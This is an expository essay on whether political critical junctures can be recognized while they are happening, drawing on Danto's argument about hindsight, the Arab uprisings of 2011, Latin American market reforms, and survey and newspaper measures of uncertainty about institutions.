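# Recognizing a critical juncture while living through it

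## What a critical juncture is and what recognizing one would mean

In political science, a critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to shape an institution for a long time afterwards. An institution here means a lasting rule or body that structures how power is used, such as a constitution, a regulator or a treaty system. The idea is that institutions mostly reproduce themselves but occasionally become easier to change. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan brought it into comparative politics in 1967, when they traced the party systems of Western Europe back to a few "crucial junctures" in each nation's past. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, find an earlier version in Max Weber's image of switchmen who set the tracks for later action. Scholars have since used the concept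 to explain weak and strong states, labour movements, welfare policy and the international orders that follow great wars. They usually identify the juncture decades later. Whether people can identify one while living through it is a separate question with several parts.

Such periods matter because of path dependence, the process by which an early choice becomes steadily harder to reverse. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated it with an island where cars have just been introduced. Drivers may keep to either side of the road, but the more of them keep left, the more reason everyone else has to keep left too. Once one side gets far enough ahead, the remaining drivers adopt it, and anyone who later wants to switch has to get the whole island to switch at once. In Arthur's account, small accidents decide which side wins, such as a dog in the road or a badly placed traffic light. Capoccia and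 Kelemen discuss the same example in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, an influential 2007 article, but object that in Europe governments often settled the question. After some years of confusion about where carts should go, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to much of the continent. They would therefore look first at the decisions of powerful people when studying political institutions.

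### Three definitions

Political scientists and economists mostly use three definitions of a critical juncture, which *Experiments About Institutions* (Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman, 2024) presents together. The oldest comes from *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991), the opening framework of a study of labour politics in eight Latin American countries. It defines a critical juncture as a period of significant change that takes distinct forms in different countries and that scholars suppose to have left distinct legacies, meaning durable institutional results. Capoccia and Kelemen define it as a short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson define it as a "major event or confluence of factors" that upsets a society's economic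 or political balance and can turn a nation sharply, for better or worse. The Black Death is one of their main examples.

The definitions differ on whether a critical juncture has to produce change. For the Colliers it does, since change is the first thing they mention. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, state the requirement more bluntly: "no legacy, no critical juncture." Capoccia and Kelemen disagree. They argue that if several outcomes were really possible, one of them was the survival of the old arrangement, so a period can have been open even if nothing changed. They call such a case a near miss. They include these cases partly because a scholar who studies only institutions that changed cannot find out what separates change from survival. For the same reason, Capoccia's earlier work on interwar Europe compared democracies that survived a crisis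 with democracies that broke down. Callen and colleagues agree with Capoccia and Kelemen and add the example of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, when some in the Chinese Communist Party considered a compromise before the hardliners prevailed.

Acemoglu and Robinson are harder to classify. Their wording does not strictly require change, but Capoccia, in the later handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, interprets their theory to mean that the disrupting event magnifies small existing institutional differences, causing nations to diverge. On this reading, the theory emphasizes the disruption and prior conditions much more than anybody's decisions.

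Some of this disagreement is about terminology. In *Crises and critical junctures in authoritarian regimes*, Volpi and Gerschewski (2020) call the open moment a "crisis" and reserve "critical juncture" for a crisis that leaves a legacy, so many crises never become junctures. One can translate between the vocabularies without losing much, but the choice matters for somebody living through the period. On Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, the juncture already exists when a participant tries to recognize it, whereas on the Colliers' definition part of it still lies in the future. Some scholars conclude from the latter that nobody can recognize a juncture before its legacy is visible. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition is therefore better for asking what participants can know, because it does not settle the answer in advance.

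### Critical for which institution, and for how long

The claim "we are living through a critical juncture" is incomplete until the speaker names an institution. Capoccia and Kelemen insist that a juncture is always a juncture for some particular institution. A country may remake its party system while keeping its type of regime, and a quiet year for the country may be decisive for a single agency. General upheaval is therefore a poor guide to whether a given institution is at a juncture. The Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics that the Colliers studied. And 1794, which most people remember for the Terror and the fall of Robespierre, was also a formative year for the rule of the road.

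A juncture must also be short relative to what it starts. A decade might sensibly count as the juncture behind an outcome a century later, Capoccia and Kelemen write, but not behind an outcome one year later. Length matters for another reason too: the longer an open period drags on, the likelier it is that the ordinary constraints on politics close in again. They combine these thoughts in a score for how critical a juncture was, which they offer as an aid to thinking and not as something historians should go off and calculate:

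criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the eventual outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The bracket is large when the probability rises a lot and ends near certainty. It is about 0.33 for a decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, but about 0.05 for a last-minute decision that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The logarithm is about 2.3 when T₀ is a decade and T₁ is a century, and about −2.3 when T₀ is a decade and T₁ is a year. A negative score means that the period was not a juncture for that outcome.

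Because P₀ is the lowest probability during the juncture, and not only before it, a near miss can score highly. An old regime's survival may look almost certain before an uprising, fall to even odds in the middle of it, and look almost certain again a year later. Someone who compared only the before and after would miss the drop.

Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish junctures from tipping points. At a tipping point, a slow cause builds up until it passes a threshold, and then the outcome changes fast. To people living through it, this may feel exactly like a juncture. But with a cumulative cause, the probability of the outcome climbs steadily beforehand, so there is no short period in which a decision matters much more than usual, even if somebody could have delayed the change just before the threshold.

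Historians disagree about how to apply this distinction to particular cases. Some scholars attribute the Reform Act of 1832, which redistributed parliamentary seats and widened the vote in Britain, to a long build-up of pressure. Thomas Ertman, whose argument Capoccia recounts, answers that people had been demanding reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, that the demand rose in hard times and fell in prosperity or national emergency, and that for decades it produced no reform. He attributes the Act to a series of decisions made between 1827 and 1835 by a few people, including the Tory leaders Peel and Wellington. If the pressure account is right, a reformer who felt in 1831 that everything depended on that year was right that change was coming but wrong about how much the year's choices mattered.

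### What there is to recognize

A participant might recognize that a shock has happened, that the future is open, or that the result will last. People, including scholars, often confuse these three things.

A shock is an event or change that disturbs existing institutions, and it is usually easy to recognize. On 11 September 2001, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow phoned David Collier and told him that the world had changed that day. In *The World Changed Today!*, Tarrow (2017) writes that he spoke out of horror more than from analysis. He had not foreseen the institutional changes he later came to think important, such as the spread of secret evidence from national security law into criminal justice and government contractors' use of the state secrets doctrine to fend off lawsuits. He had recognized the shock, but a shock may or may not lead to a juncture. Collier and Munck therefore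 want scholars to speak of a "post-9/11" juncture in American law and never of a 9/11 juncture.

Openness is a fact about the present, but it is hard to establish because it concerns things that could happen and mostly will not. Capoccia says historians should identify the key decision-makers, which options were historically available and not merely imaginable, how close those people came to choosing differently, and what would probably have followed if they had. Historians can use archives for this, while participants have to rely on newspapers and rumour. Callen and colleagues propose a shortcut for participants, which is to survey how much citizens' expectations about their future institutions vary.

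The claim that the result will last is a forecast, and the standard for judging it is loose. Every legacy eventually ends, as the Colliers say. Collier and Munck ask how long a legacy must last to count, but they give no figure and suggest only that scholars weigh its duration against the length of the juncture.

With these separated, we can sort contemporaries' judgments into hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is recognizing a formative moment as formative, a miss is taking a formative moment for an ordinary one, and a false alarm is taking an ordinary moment for a formative one. Near misses are harder to classify. Someone who announces during one that everything is open to change is right, but if they add that the new order will last, that part is a false alarm.

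### Egypt and Tunisia in 2011

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and on 14 January 2011, after four weeks of spreading protest, President Ben Ali fled the country. By then nobody could overlook the shock, but people took longer to recognize that the situation was open. Volpi and Gerschewski report that talk of "revolution" and "regime change" became noticeable in public only after several weeks of protests, near the end of the uprising. Many of the young men making the change had local, short-term aims.

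Egypt followed at once. President Hosni Mubarak fell on 11 February after eighteen days of demonstrations, and in 2012 Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood to succeed him. The army deposed Morsi in July 2013 and has dominated the state since. Callen and colleagues count Cairo in 2011 as a near miss, a real juncture in which change did not occur. Jason Brownlee, Tarek Masoud and Andrew Reynolds suspected that the protesters of 2011 "may have perceived a structural opportunity where one did not exist". If so, at least some of the uprisings were false alarms. Volpi and Gerschewski quote this line and object that such reasoning treats what happened as the only thing that could have happened. The objection is fair, but it does not by itself show that a different outcome was close.

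It helps more to specify which institution is open to change. According to an account in Jadaliyya, an online magazine on the Middle East, Mubarak and the military council apparently struck a deal that spared him an undignified flight and "sustained overall military supremacy". If so, the presidency was open to change in 2011, but the army's power over it may never have been.

Acemoglu and Robinson, who wrote a leading definition of critical junctures, misjudged whether the change in Egypt would last, though they hedged. They were right about the shock and at least arguably right that the outcome was open. They were finishing *Why Nations Fail* as these events unfolded. In its preface, quoted in the Inquirer's *Arab Spring*, a Philippine newspaper article, they described the political transformation that poor societies need in order to grow rich, and saw evidence that it "may be happening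 in Egypt". In August 2012 Acemoglu told the journalist Ingwerson (2012) of a fear that the old elites would reclaim power, but he remained optimistic. He thought the biggest check on the Brotherhood was that people had learned to go out on the streets. "Not the army," he added. Eleven months later huge crowds did go out on the streets against Morsi, and the army took power.

For years, Tunisia looked like the opposite case. It adopted a democratic constitution in January 2014, and that December Bellin (2014), a specialist on Arab politics, wrote that Egypt and Tunisia had clearly diverged by the third year, with Tunisia the success. At that point, the enthusiasts of 2011 would have seemed right about Tunisia. Then in July 2021 President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, and the following year he replaced the constitution with one that concentrates power in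 the presidency. In lecture slides, Robinson (2024) distinguishes the ability to oust a regime from the ability to agree on what should replace it, and judges that agreement failed in both countries. He was assessing the same events of January 2011 as Bellin, but with about ten more years of evidence on what followed.

Callen and colleagues, also writing in 2024, still list Tunis in 2011 with Havana in 1958 and Leipzig in 1989 as junctures in which change occurred. They and Robinson need not disagree, because the change occurred but did not last. Nobody has set a threshold for whether ten years of democracy amount to a legacy. Tunisians took three years to agree on a constitution and then used it for seven and a half. Collier and Munck's 2022 framework includes an "aftermath", a period when opponents contest the changes and either reverse them or come to accept them. If the whole decade belongs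 to the aftermath, Tunisia was a near miss that took ten years to recognize, and Bellin's verdict came too early.

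## The view that only hindsight can tell

Bellin counted Tunisia a success on three years of evidence, which turned out to be too little. Many scholars conclude from cases like this that nobody can recognize a critical juncture until its legacy is visible. The argument that this is impossible in principle comes from the American philosopher Arthur Danto, who was writing about history in general. Political scientists have added examples of colleagues whose work on recent upheavals was made outdated by later events.

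### Danto's narrative sentences

Danto set out the argument in a 1962 article, "Narrative Sentences". He reprinted it almost unchanged in a later book, as Roth (2012) points out in *The Pasts*. The article is about a kind of sentence common in history books, such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." In May of that year, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and a secretary out of a castle window, and fighting followed. The sentence is about 1618, but it is true only because the war ended in 1648. Van den Akker (2025), in *Knowledge and Narrative*, quotes Danto's definition of narrative sentences, which "refer to at least two time-separated events" but describe only the earliest.

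Danto then imagines an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything at the moment it happens, including what goes on in people's heads, and writes it all down at once. The Chronicler's record for 1618 would give the height of the window and the private hopes of everyone in the room, but it would not contain the sentence about the Thirty Years War. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. To say why an event mattered, historians connect it with later events, and they do this in narrative sentences.
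2. A narrative sentence is true only if the later event actually takes place.
3. The Chronicler knows everything that has happened so far and nothing of what comes next.
4. The Chronicler therefore cannot write narrative sentences about the events of the day, and even a flawless record of them leaves out why they mattered.

The argument applies even to careful, well-informed people. *What did Danto show?*, a philosophy preprint that accepts the argument, explains how unusual this is. Someone who does not understand an event can normally learn more by investigating, but in Danto's cases, more information about the present does not help until the later events happen. The preprint borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When a group of animals splits off from its population, whether a new species has begun depends on what happens over many generations, so no biologist can tell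 at the time that speciation is starting.

The Colliers' definition requires a legacy, so under it "A critical juncture began in Tunis in January 2011" is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense. His argument mostly doesn't apply to Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, under which a period can be a critical juncture without leaving a legacy. The argument therefore bears on the forecast that a result will last, and hardly at all on the claim that the future is open.

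Danto's argument needs another step even to rule out forecasts. In *Danto's Dialectic*, Haddock agrees that to know why an event matters one must know about later events, but he points out that one need not live after them. Astronomers know the dates of future eclipses. Danto therefore has to show that people cannot know the future, and Haddock finds two attempts to do so. The first is that statements about the future are not yet true or false, so there is nothing to know. Haddock replies that Danto assumes this without argument. Someone who said in December 1980 that Argentina would invade the Falkland Islands could have meant that Argentina invades at some time after that date, and a claim of that form may simply be true.

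Danto's other argument against foreknowledge is that people can act to falsify predictions. If someone could easily have prevented an outcome, a person who predicted it correctly was lucky and did not know it would happen. Haddock finds this plausible for outcomes that people can easily change. He concludes that Danto found a limit to foreknowledge but did not show that foreknowledge is impossible.

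That limit matters a great deal for critical junctures. People's choices can still decide the outcome, so any belief about which outcome will win could easily prove false. In 2012 nobody could know that Tunisia would get a democratic constitution, because the parties drafting it could have walked out. But anyone who knew they could walk out knew something about how open the situation was.

### The Colliers' seventy years

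Danto's argument leaves open how long one has to wait. Boas (2017), in *Potential Mistakes, Plausible Options*, gives a rough answer for political science, using the Colliers' study. In their eight countries, the reform period began on average in 1921, seven decades before they published. Boas argues that if the Colliers had done the study in the 1940s or 1950s, they would have got the outcome badly wrong in most countries.

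This is because the effects swung back and forth. The Colliers were studying the first sustained attempts by Latin American states to support and shape trade unions. Where a government had mobilized workers and moved politics to the left, a move to the right might follow, and later a return towards the centre-left. A scholar writing in 1950 would have seen many countries partway through this sequence and mistaken the latest reaction for the final result. By 1991 the Colliers had clear end points for their study. Military coups in the 1960s and 1970s had interrupted party politics in five of the eight countries, and the debt crisis of the 1980s had changed economic conditions in all of them. They could also draw on many books about single countries, which other scholars had taken decades to write.

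Nobody carried out the study of 1950, so Boas's claim is a well-informed guess about what it would have found. The claim also concerns only errors about where Argentina's unions and parties would end up. A scholar who made that error might still have noticed that the government was remaking relations between them.

### Roberts and the return of the left

Kenneth Roberts, a political scientist at Cornell, tried to do without that distance, and describes the attempt in *Pitfalls and Opportunities* (Roberts 2017). In the autumn of 1994, as a new assistant professor, he taught the Colliers' book to a graduate seminar. The class ended in an argument over whether the political order the book described was finished. For decades Latin American states had directed economic development, but after the debt crisis every country in the region had turned to market reforms. Roberts left convinced that a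 new era had begun. With what he calls a "mixture of naiveté and hubris", he decided to write the sequel, which took him twenty years.

Roberts published an early version of the argument in 2002. Before the crisis, some countries had party systems that mobilized workers as a class, while in others elites had always dominated the parties. He argued that the crisis and the reforms had destroyed the class basis of the labour-mobilizing systems and made them resemble the elite ones. Across the region, parties now revolved around individual politicians and their patronage networks. He called this "re-oligarchization". Boas considers his account an accurate description of Latin American party systems at the time.

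Roberts's account was a poor guide to what came next, because he had mistaken one step in a series of reactions for the last. In October 2002 Brazilians elected Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former union leader, and over the next few years left-wing parties that appealed to class came to power in much of Latin America. Hugo Chávez had governed Venezuela since 1999, but in 2002 one could still take him for an exception.

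The left's return also changed Roberts's explanation. In the first draft of his book, he had traced the differences between countries to conditions before the crisis. In his account, countries with labour-mobilizing parties and ambitious state-led development had suffered the worst crises, and nothing politicians did during the reforms was decisive. But the left returned in two quite different ways, and the earlier conditions did not determine which of the two occurred in a given country.

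In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, conservatives had led the reforms while a major left-wing party opposed them, so voters who resented the reforms could support that party. The established left grew, won national elections and governed fairly moderately. In Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Argentina, populist or centre-left parties had adopted the reforms themselves. Opponents of the reforms had no major party to represent them, so they turned to mass protest and then to new movements, and the old party systems partly or completely broke down. Rivals of the reforming parties often lost support too, because some of their voters had mainly been voting against a party that now held much the same position.

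Roberts had therefore changed his mind about whether the reform years were open. He argued in the draft that earlier conditions had largely fixed the outcome, but in the book he finally published in 2014, he argued that the way politicians lined up for or against reform had decided it. This is better evidence for the hindsight view than the failed forecast is, because it concerns openness, which Danto's argument hardly addresses. Yet the main facts in his final explanation, such as which party was passing the reforms and whether a large left-wing party opposed them, were in the newspapers by the early 1990s. Roberts lacked a theory for recognizing that these facts mattered. Someone who has his theory now can try it on the next wave of reforms without waiting twenty years.

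Boas asks why an analysis that ends in 2014 should be more reliable than one that ends in 2002. A year after Roberts's book appeared, the conservative Mauricio Macri won the Argentine presidency and an opposition alliance won Venezuela's legislative elections. Roberts had classified both countries as unstable, but Boas speculated that their politics might be settling into a stable contest between populists and their opponents, as had happened after earlier populist upheavals there. Later events have only partly supported this idea. In 2023 Argentines elected Javier Milei, who had run against both the Peronists and the established anti-Peronist coalition.

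Roberts's stable cases have had surprises too. Huge protests broke out in Chile in 2019, and two years later neither of the coalitions that had governed since 1990 reached the presidential run-off. But the run-off was still between left and right. Roberts had expected that division to outlast the left's time in power and considered it the most important legacy of the reforms.

### Small legal changes after 11 September

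In the essay that opens with his telephone call to Collier, Tarrow argues that people cannot recognize critical junctures as they occur, because lasting change often comes in small steps. He takes this idea from the political scientists Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen. A policy may stay the same while circumstances change its effects, or officials may use an old rule for a new purpose. Tarrow adds a process he calls spillover, in which a change spreads from one area of government to another before observers or even policymakers see what it implies.

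For example, the state secrets doctrine, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court, has spread into disputes over patents, trade secrets, employment and environmental law. Tarrow argues that such changes are dangerous because nobody can predict them.

Capoccia sees a problem with combining junctures and gradual change in this way. He argues that if people can keep reinterpreting an institution for as long as it exists, there is little reason to study the moment it began. Tarrow replies that a shock can start the small changes by upsetting relations among the main actors and bringing them together in new combinations. His reply seems right, but it makes the juncture much harder to date.

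However, Tarrow's general claim is too strong, and his own essay contains some of the evidence against it. He closes with Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented in 1944 when the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson predicted spillover at the time, comparing the principle that the Court had accepted to a loaded weapon ready for later governments to pick up.

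After 2001 the warnings also came fairly early. In 2003 the law professor David Cole published an article comparing the war on terrorism with McCarthyism. Ellen Yaroshefsky described secret evidence "seeping into the criminal justice system" in 2006, and Laura Donohue documented the wider use of the state secrets doctrine in 2010. So lawyers could see the particular changes within five to nine years, and those who knew the history of emergency powers had reason to expect similar changes even earlier.

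### How much hindsight is enough

Scholars who agree that hindsight is necessary disagree about how much is needed. Collier and Munck, who edited the 2017 symposium to which Boas, Roberts and Tarrow contributed, describe the disagreement. With some fifteen years of hindsight, Tarrow treats the legal changes after 2001 as a juncture. Roberts defends his own case after two or three decades, while Boas and Robert Kaufman, another contributor, think it is too early to be sure about the market reforms.

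Kaufman (2017), in *Great Transformations but no Critical Junctures?*, is even more cautious about recent shocks. He declines to call the Great Recession, the rise and decline of Chinese demand for exports, or the political troubles of Europe and the United States a critical juncture for Latin America. The changes they caused may last, new shocks may alter them, or the old arrangements may come back. He also notes that during earlier transitions to democracy, many scholars believed the pacts made at the time would affect the stability of the new regimes. In hindsight, he finds little evidence that they did.

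Like Capoccia and Kelemen, he recommends asking about particular institutions, such as a court system or a pension policy. He also suspects this may be a long period without equilibrium, in which old behaviour has gone and nothing stable has replaced it. If so, waiting will not help much, since there may be no end point to wait for.

Hindsight is also weak at showing whether a period was open, because the outcomes that did not happen remain unobserved even after archives become available. Kaufman thinks historians can usefully speculate about a small change, such as the failure of the 1914 attempt on Archduke Franz Ferdinand's life, but this is much harder when many people were acting in several political arenas at once. Knowing the outcome can also make it look inevitable, a complaint Volpi and Gerschewski made about sceptical accounts of the Arab uprisings.

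Roth goes further and argues that there is no single fixed past for historians to find, because people always partly create the past through the descriptions they choose. Even someone who rejects that can accept that judgments made in hindsight depend on when they are made. The market reforms looked different in 2014 than in 2002, and in 2017 Boas was already expecting another revision.

### Knowledge and probability

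Even if participants cannot know whether a legacy will follow, they may still be able to judge how likely one is. Van den Akker distinguishes predicting an event from having predicted it correctly, and only the second requires the event to have happened. His example is Danto's own book. In 1965 there was probably some evidence that it would become a classic, though different evidence than in 1985, when a new edition came out.

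Nobody in 1618 could have known that the fighting in Bohemia would start a thirty-year war, but people did know that the truce between Spain and the Dutch would expire in 1621. That was a reason to think this revolt was more likely than most local revolts to grow into a long, wider war.

Such a probability is sound if it matches how often the outcome occurs. Of all the upheavals to which a person gives a 30 per cent chance of leaving a lasting institution, about three in ten should leave one. Danto's argument does not rule this out, and researchers have since tested his claim statistically to see how well contemporaries do. *What did Danto show?* says his cases have negligible practical importance because everyone already knew that explanations of unfinished events must wait. That seems a little too dismissive, since people often announce the meaning of unfinished events. But the paper is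 right that the argument gives nobody a reason to stop investigating.

Missing concepts are a more serious obstacle to good probabilities. *What did Danto show?* distinguishes this problem from that of an undecided future, and illustrates it with Charles Darwin's 1831 trip to a Welsh valley. He and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining the rocks for fossils, but neither noticed the scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines all around them, which were plain signs of a vanished glacier. The facts were already there, but neither man was thinking about glaciers. Someone in that position cannot give odds on the right explanation, because it is not among the possibilities they are considering. They can at most leave some probability for things they have not thought of. Roberts's first draft had a similar gap, since he was not yet looking at which parties had led the reforms and which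 had opposed them.

People who judge how long an institution will last also get few chances to correct themselves. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who judges that an institution will last fifty years may never learn whether they were right.

A rough judgment can still be useful. In 1814, after the allied powers met at Chaumont, the British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, said that "a great moral change" was coming in Europe. The historian Glenda Sluga, whose work van den Akker discusses, also considers the meeting important, because it anticipated the international politics of the nineteenth century, though Castlereagh could not have described it that way. He also thought that the principles of freedom were in full operation, which is hard to reconcile with the restored monarchies that followed. He was right that a large change was under way but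 partly wrong about what it was. Roberts may have been right in the same way in 1994, when he was convinced that a new era had begun.

### Two early tests

Boas suggests that scholars check what they can before a legacy exists, instead of waiting seventy years. They can check whether the change is discontinuous, meaning a break with what went before rather than another small step in an old trend, and whether it is happening differently in different countries.

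By 2002 Latin America's market reforms met both criteria. The debt crisis had raised political questions that did not simply grow out of those of the 1970s. And although party systems had come to resemble one another, each country had taken its own route to that point. Boas adds that scholars can meanwhile debate rival explanations and look for signs that the changes are provoking a reaction or reinforcing themselves.

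In his usage, an upheaval that fails either test is not a critical juncture, but passing both does not confirm that it is one. Egypt's upheaval in 2011 would have passed, since the break was sudden and neighbouring countries took different courses, yet the army was back in charge two years later. Passing still makes a lasting legacy more likely, because the tests rule out some upheavals that will not leave one. Suppose, for illustration, that one upheaval in ten leaves a lasting legacy, and that all of those pass both tests, as do a third of the others. An upheaval that passes then has a 25 per cent chance of leaving a legacy, instead of 10 per cent.

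The first test conflicts with Tarrow's case, however. If the legal changes after 2001 came in steps so small that few people noticed, an observer looking for a sharp break would probably have ruled out a juncture that Tarrow believes was real. The second test needs several countries going through something similar, so it cannot help with a unique institution such as the United Nations Security Council. Collier and Munck allow scholars to compare a single case with what might have happened instead, but a participant would have to work out the alternatives without the archives.

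## The view that openness can be measured as it happens

Researchers can apply Boas's tests only after a sharp break has occurred. Callen and colleagues suggest looking at people's expectations instead. If a survey can show that citizens no longer know what rules they will be living under in a few years, researchers could find a critical juncture while its outcome is still undecided. Danto's argument hardly applies to this proposal, which concerns only openness and doesn't forecast the juncture's legacy.

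### The argument

Callen and colleagues, like Capoccia and Kelemen, start from the idea that a critical juncture can end in more than one set of institutions, including the old one. They reason that people living through one will hold dispersed beliefs about the future rules. Beliefs can be dispersed within one person's mind and across people. A shopkeeper in Cairo in February 2011 might have thought army rule, an elected Islamist government and a return of the old ruling party all fairly likely, while her neighbour felt sure of one of them. Surveys can record both kinds of dispersion. Callen and colleagues conclude that regular surveys about a population's future institutions should show dispersion rising before the outcome arrives. In 2024 nobody was doing this on a large scale, and they named it as the next step in their research.

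The weakest step is from openness to dispersed beliefs. Callen and colleagues say that citizens in Prague in 1968, Havana in 1958 and Leipzig in 1989 "very likely had diffuse beliefs" about their future institutions. That seems plausible, but they infer it from the situation rather than from surveys, and they know how each episode ended.

The conclusion also depends on dispersion being low in ordinary times. Suppose that one country in twenty is at a critical juncture in a given year, and that surveys find high dispersion in 90 per cent of those countries and 20 per cent of the others. A country with high dispersion would then have about a 19 per cent chance of being at a juncture. That is nearly four times the rate for all countries, but about four in five countries with high dispersion would still not be at a juncture.

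Even a survey that gave poor warning of a critical juncture would be worth having, because beliefs are hard to recover later. Archives seldom record what ordinary people expected, and people tend to adjust their memories to fit what happened. Historians would also like to know which changes people saw coming. *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold* (Callen, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same three economists and two co-authors, gives an admittedly speculative example about British landowners before the commercial revolution. If a new source of silver had suddenly made merchants powerful, the landowners might have fought back hard. If they had watched trade grow and merchants gather allies in Parliament, some would have sent their sons to study law or train with bankers, and might have been readier to compromise when the conflict came. Institutions could therefore have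 turned out differently even if the merchants were equally powerful in both cases.

### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a country will still hold competitive elections in ten years. Write pᵢ for the probability that person i gives to "yes", and p̄ for the average of these probabilities across the population. Then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

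The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right measures doubt within persons, which is greatest when everybody says 50 per cent and zero when everybody is certain. The second term measures disagreement between persons. Here are three invented populations:

| Answers | Within persons | Between persons | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
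| Everyone says 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half say 95%, half say 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

When everyone gives the current rules a 95 per cent chance of lasting, the rules look settled, though everyone may be wrong. Parties plan for the next election, and a general who wanted to cancel it would expect to have almost no support.

When everyone puts the odds at 50 per cent, people don't know which outcome to prepare for. Officials try to stay on good terms with both sides, and firms put off investments. One piece of news, such as a garrison changing sides, could shift everyone's estimate at once.

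The divided population has the same total variance but very different politics. Each of two camps is nearly sure of getting its way, so neither has much reason to bargain, and they may end up in a war that both expect to win. Hardly anyone in this country feels that the future is undecided, and only someone who compared the two camps would notice that it is.

A poll that published only the average would report 50 per cent for both of the last two countries. The total variance would also be the same, because for a yes-or-no question it depends only on the average. Interviewers have to ask each person for a probability to find out whether people are individually unsure or disagree with one another.

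Real institutional questions often have more than two possible answers, in which case the survey's designer has to list them in advance. If the arrangement that eventually wins is one nobody has thought of, like the glacier Darwin overlooked, the survey may show a consensus that means very little.

### The Afghan survey

Callen and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a large opinion poll that NATO ran in Afghanistan to track its progress there. Every quarter, interviewers asked a new representative sample of about 11,500 people, among other things, whether the National Army would be able to defeat the "Opposing Government Elements", meaning the Taliban, in the next few years. Callen and colleagues treat this as a question about institutions. An army victory would have preserved the constitution, with its elections and its protections for women and minorities, whereas the Taliban still aimed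 to restore a theocracy.

In September 2008, when the poll began, 38.77 per cent of Afghans polled expected the army to win, 23.09 per cent expected it to lose, and 33.74 per cent were unsure. Over the next eight years the share expecting victory usually stayed above 30 per cent. Afghans were divided about the outcome, while some outside observers had been certain all along that any foreign plan for the country would fail.

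The poll did not ask for probabilities, so it cannot separate doubt from division very well. For a rough calculation, we can leave out the 4 per cent or so who gave some other answer and treat the unsure as saying 50 per cent. If everyone else was completely certain, the total variance is about 0.24, and a little over a third of it lies within persons. If they would instead have said 90 or 10 per cent, the total hardly changes, but about three-fifths of it lies within persons. Belief dispersion was therefore close to its maximum of 0.25, but we cannot say whether Afghanistan was more like the doubtful country in the table or the divided one.

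The question also measures expectations about institutions less well than Callen and colleagues suggest. Someone who expected a long stalemate could truthfully answer that the army would not defeat the Taliban in the next few years and still expect the republic to survive. So some of the 23 per cent may not have been predicting a theocracy.

Since NATO sponsored the poll, respondents may also have told interviewers what they thought NATO wanted to hear. Callen and colleagues answer that beliefs moved with the news. The share expecting a Taliban defeat rose by roughly 8 percentage points after the press leaked a request for 60,000 more American troops, and it fell by almost as much after news that troops would withdraw. Those changes are large for a sample of this size, and they show that people were reacting to events and not just being polite, though politeness could still have raised the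 share in every quarter.

Callen and colleagues then examined whether these beliefs correlated with behaviour. An Afghan with a dispute could take it to a state court or to a shura, an informal local council. A court's ruling is worth more if people expect the state that issued it to last, so they predicted that people would use the courts more where many expected the army to win. They also predicted a weaker effect where neighbours disagreed about the war, because even someone confident that the army would win might doubt that their opponent in a lawsuit would obey the judge.

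The evidence for this second prediction is weak. On average, about 21 per cent of respondents had taken a dispute to a state court. In the main estimate, when the share expecting victory in a district rises by ten percentage points, court use rises by about 0.7 points if beliefs there are fairly concentrated (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the poll's five-point scale), but by only about 0.2 points if the standard deviation is 1. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and not even at that level when Callen and colleagues allow each district its own trend over time. They describe the pattern as robust to this change, and its direction and most of its size do survive, but it could easily be noise.

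The district figures are noisy. Interviewers reached around 40 people per district each quarter, so chance alone would typically put the share expecting victory about 8 points off. The question about courts also covered the previous five years, so many people must have gone to court well before they formed the beliefs they reported, and a court that worked well may have made them more confident in the state. Even a strong result would show only that shared expectations affect what people do, not that dispersion marks a critical juncture.

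Callen and colleagues say the whole period from 2001 to 2021 was plausibly one critical juncture, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a juncture be short. On Capoccia and Kelemen's score, a twenty-year juncture gets a negative number for any outcome less than twenty years after its end. This one ended when the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, so the score would be negative for any outcome before 2041. The poll also began seven years into the period and offers no settled years for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether dispersion was unusually high. In other cases a quarterly poll would be too slow, as with Egypt's uprising against Mubarak, which lasted eighteen days.

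### Two centuries of *The Times*

Newspapers appear daily and go back much further than opinion polls. In a 2026 study, Callen and colleagues used the archive of *The Times* of London, which has 11.95 million articles published between 1800 and 2019. They concentrated on the period from 1900 onward and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to detect uncertainty about institutions. The classifier uses a large language model, so it can take account of context, whereas older methods searched for particular words.

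*Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) shows step by step how researchers train and check such a classifier, using a related measure, the economic policy uncertainty index. The economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis introduced that index in 2016. Their rule counts an article if it contains at least one word from each of three groups: the economy, policy and uncertainty. To check the rule, they had people read about 12,000 articles and mark the ones that discussed uncertainty over economic policy.

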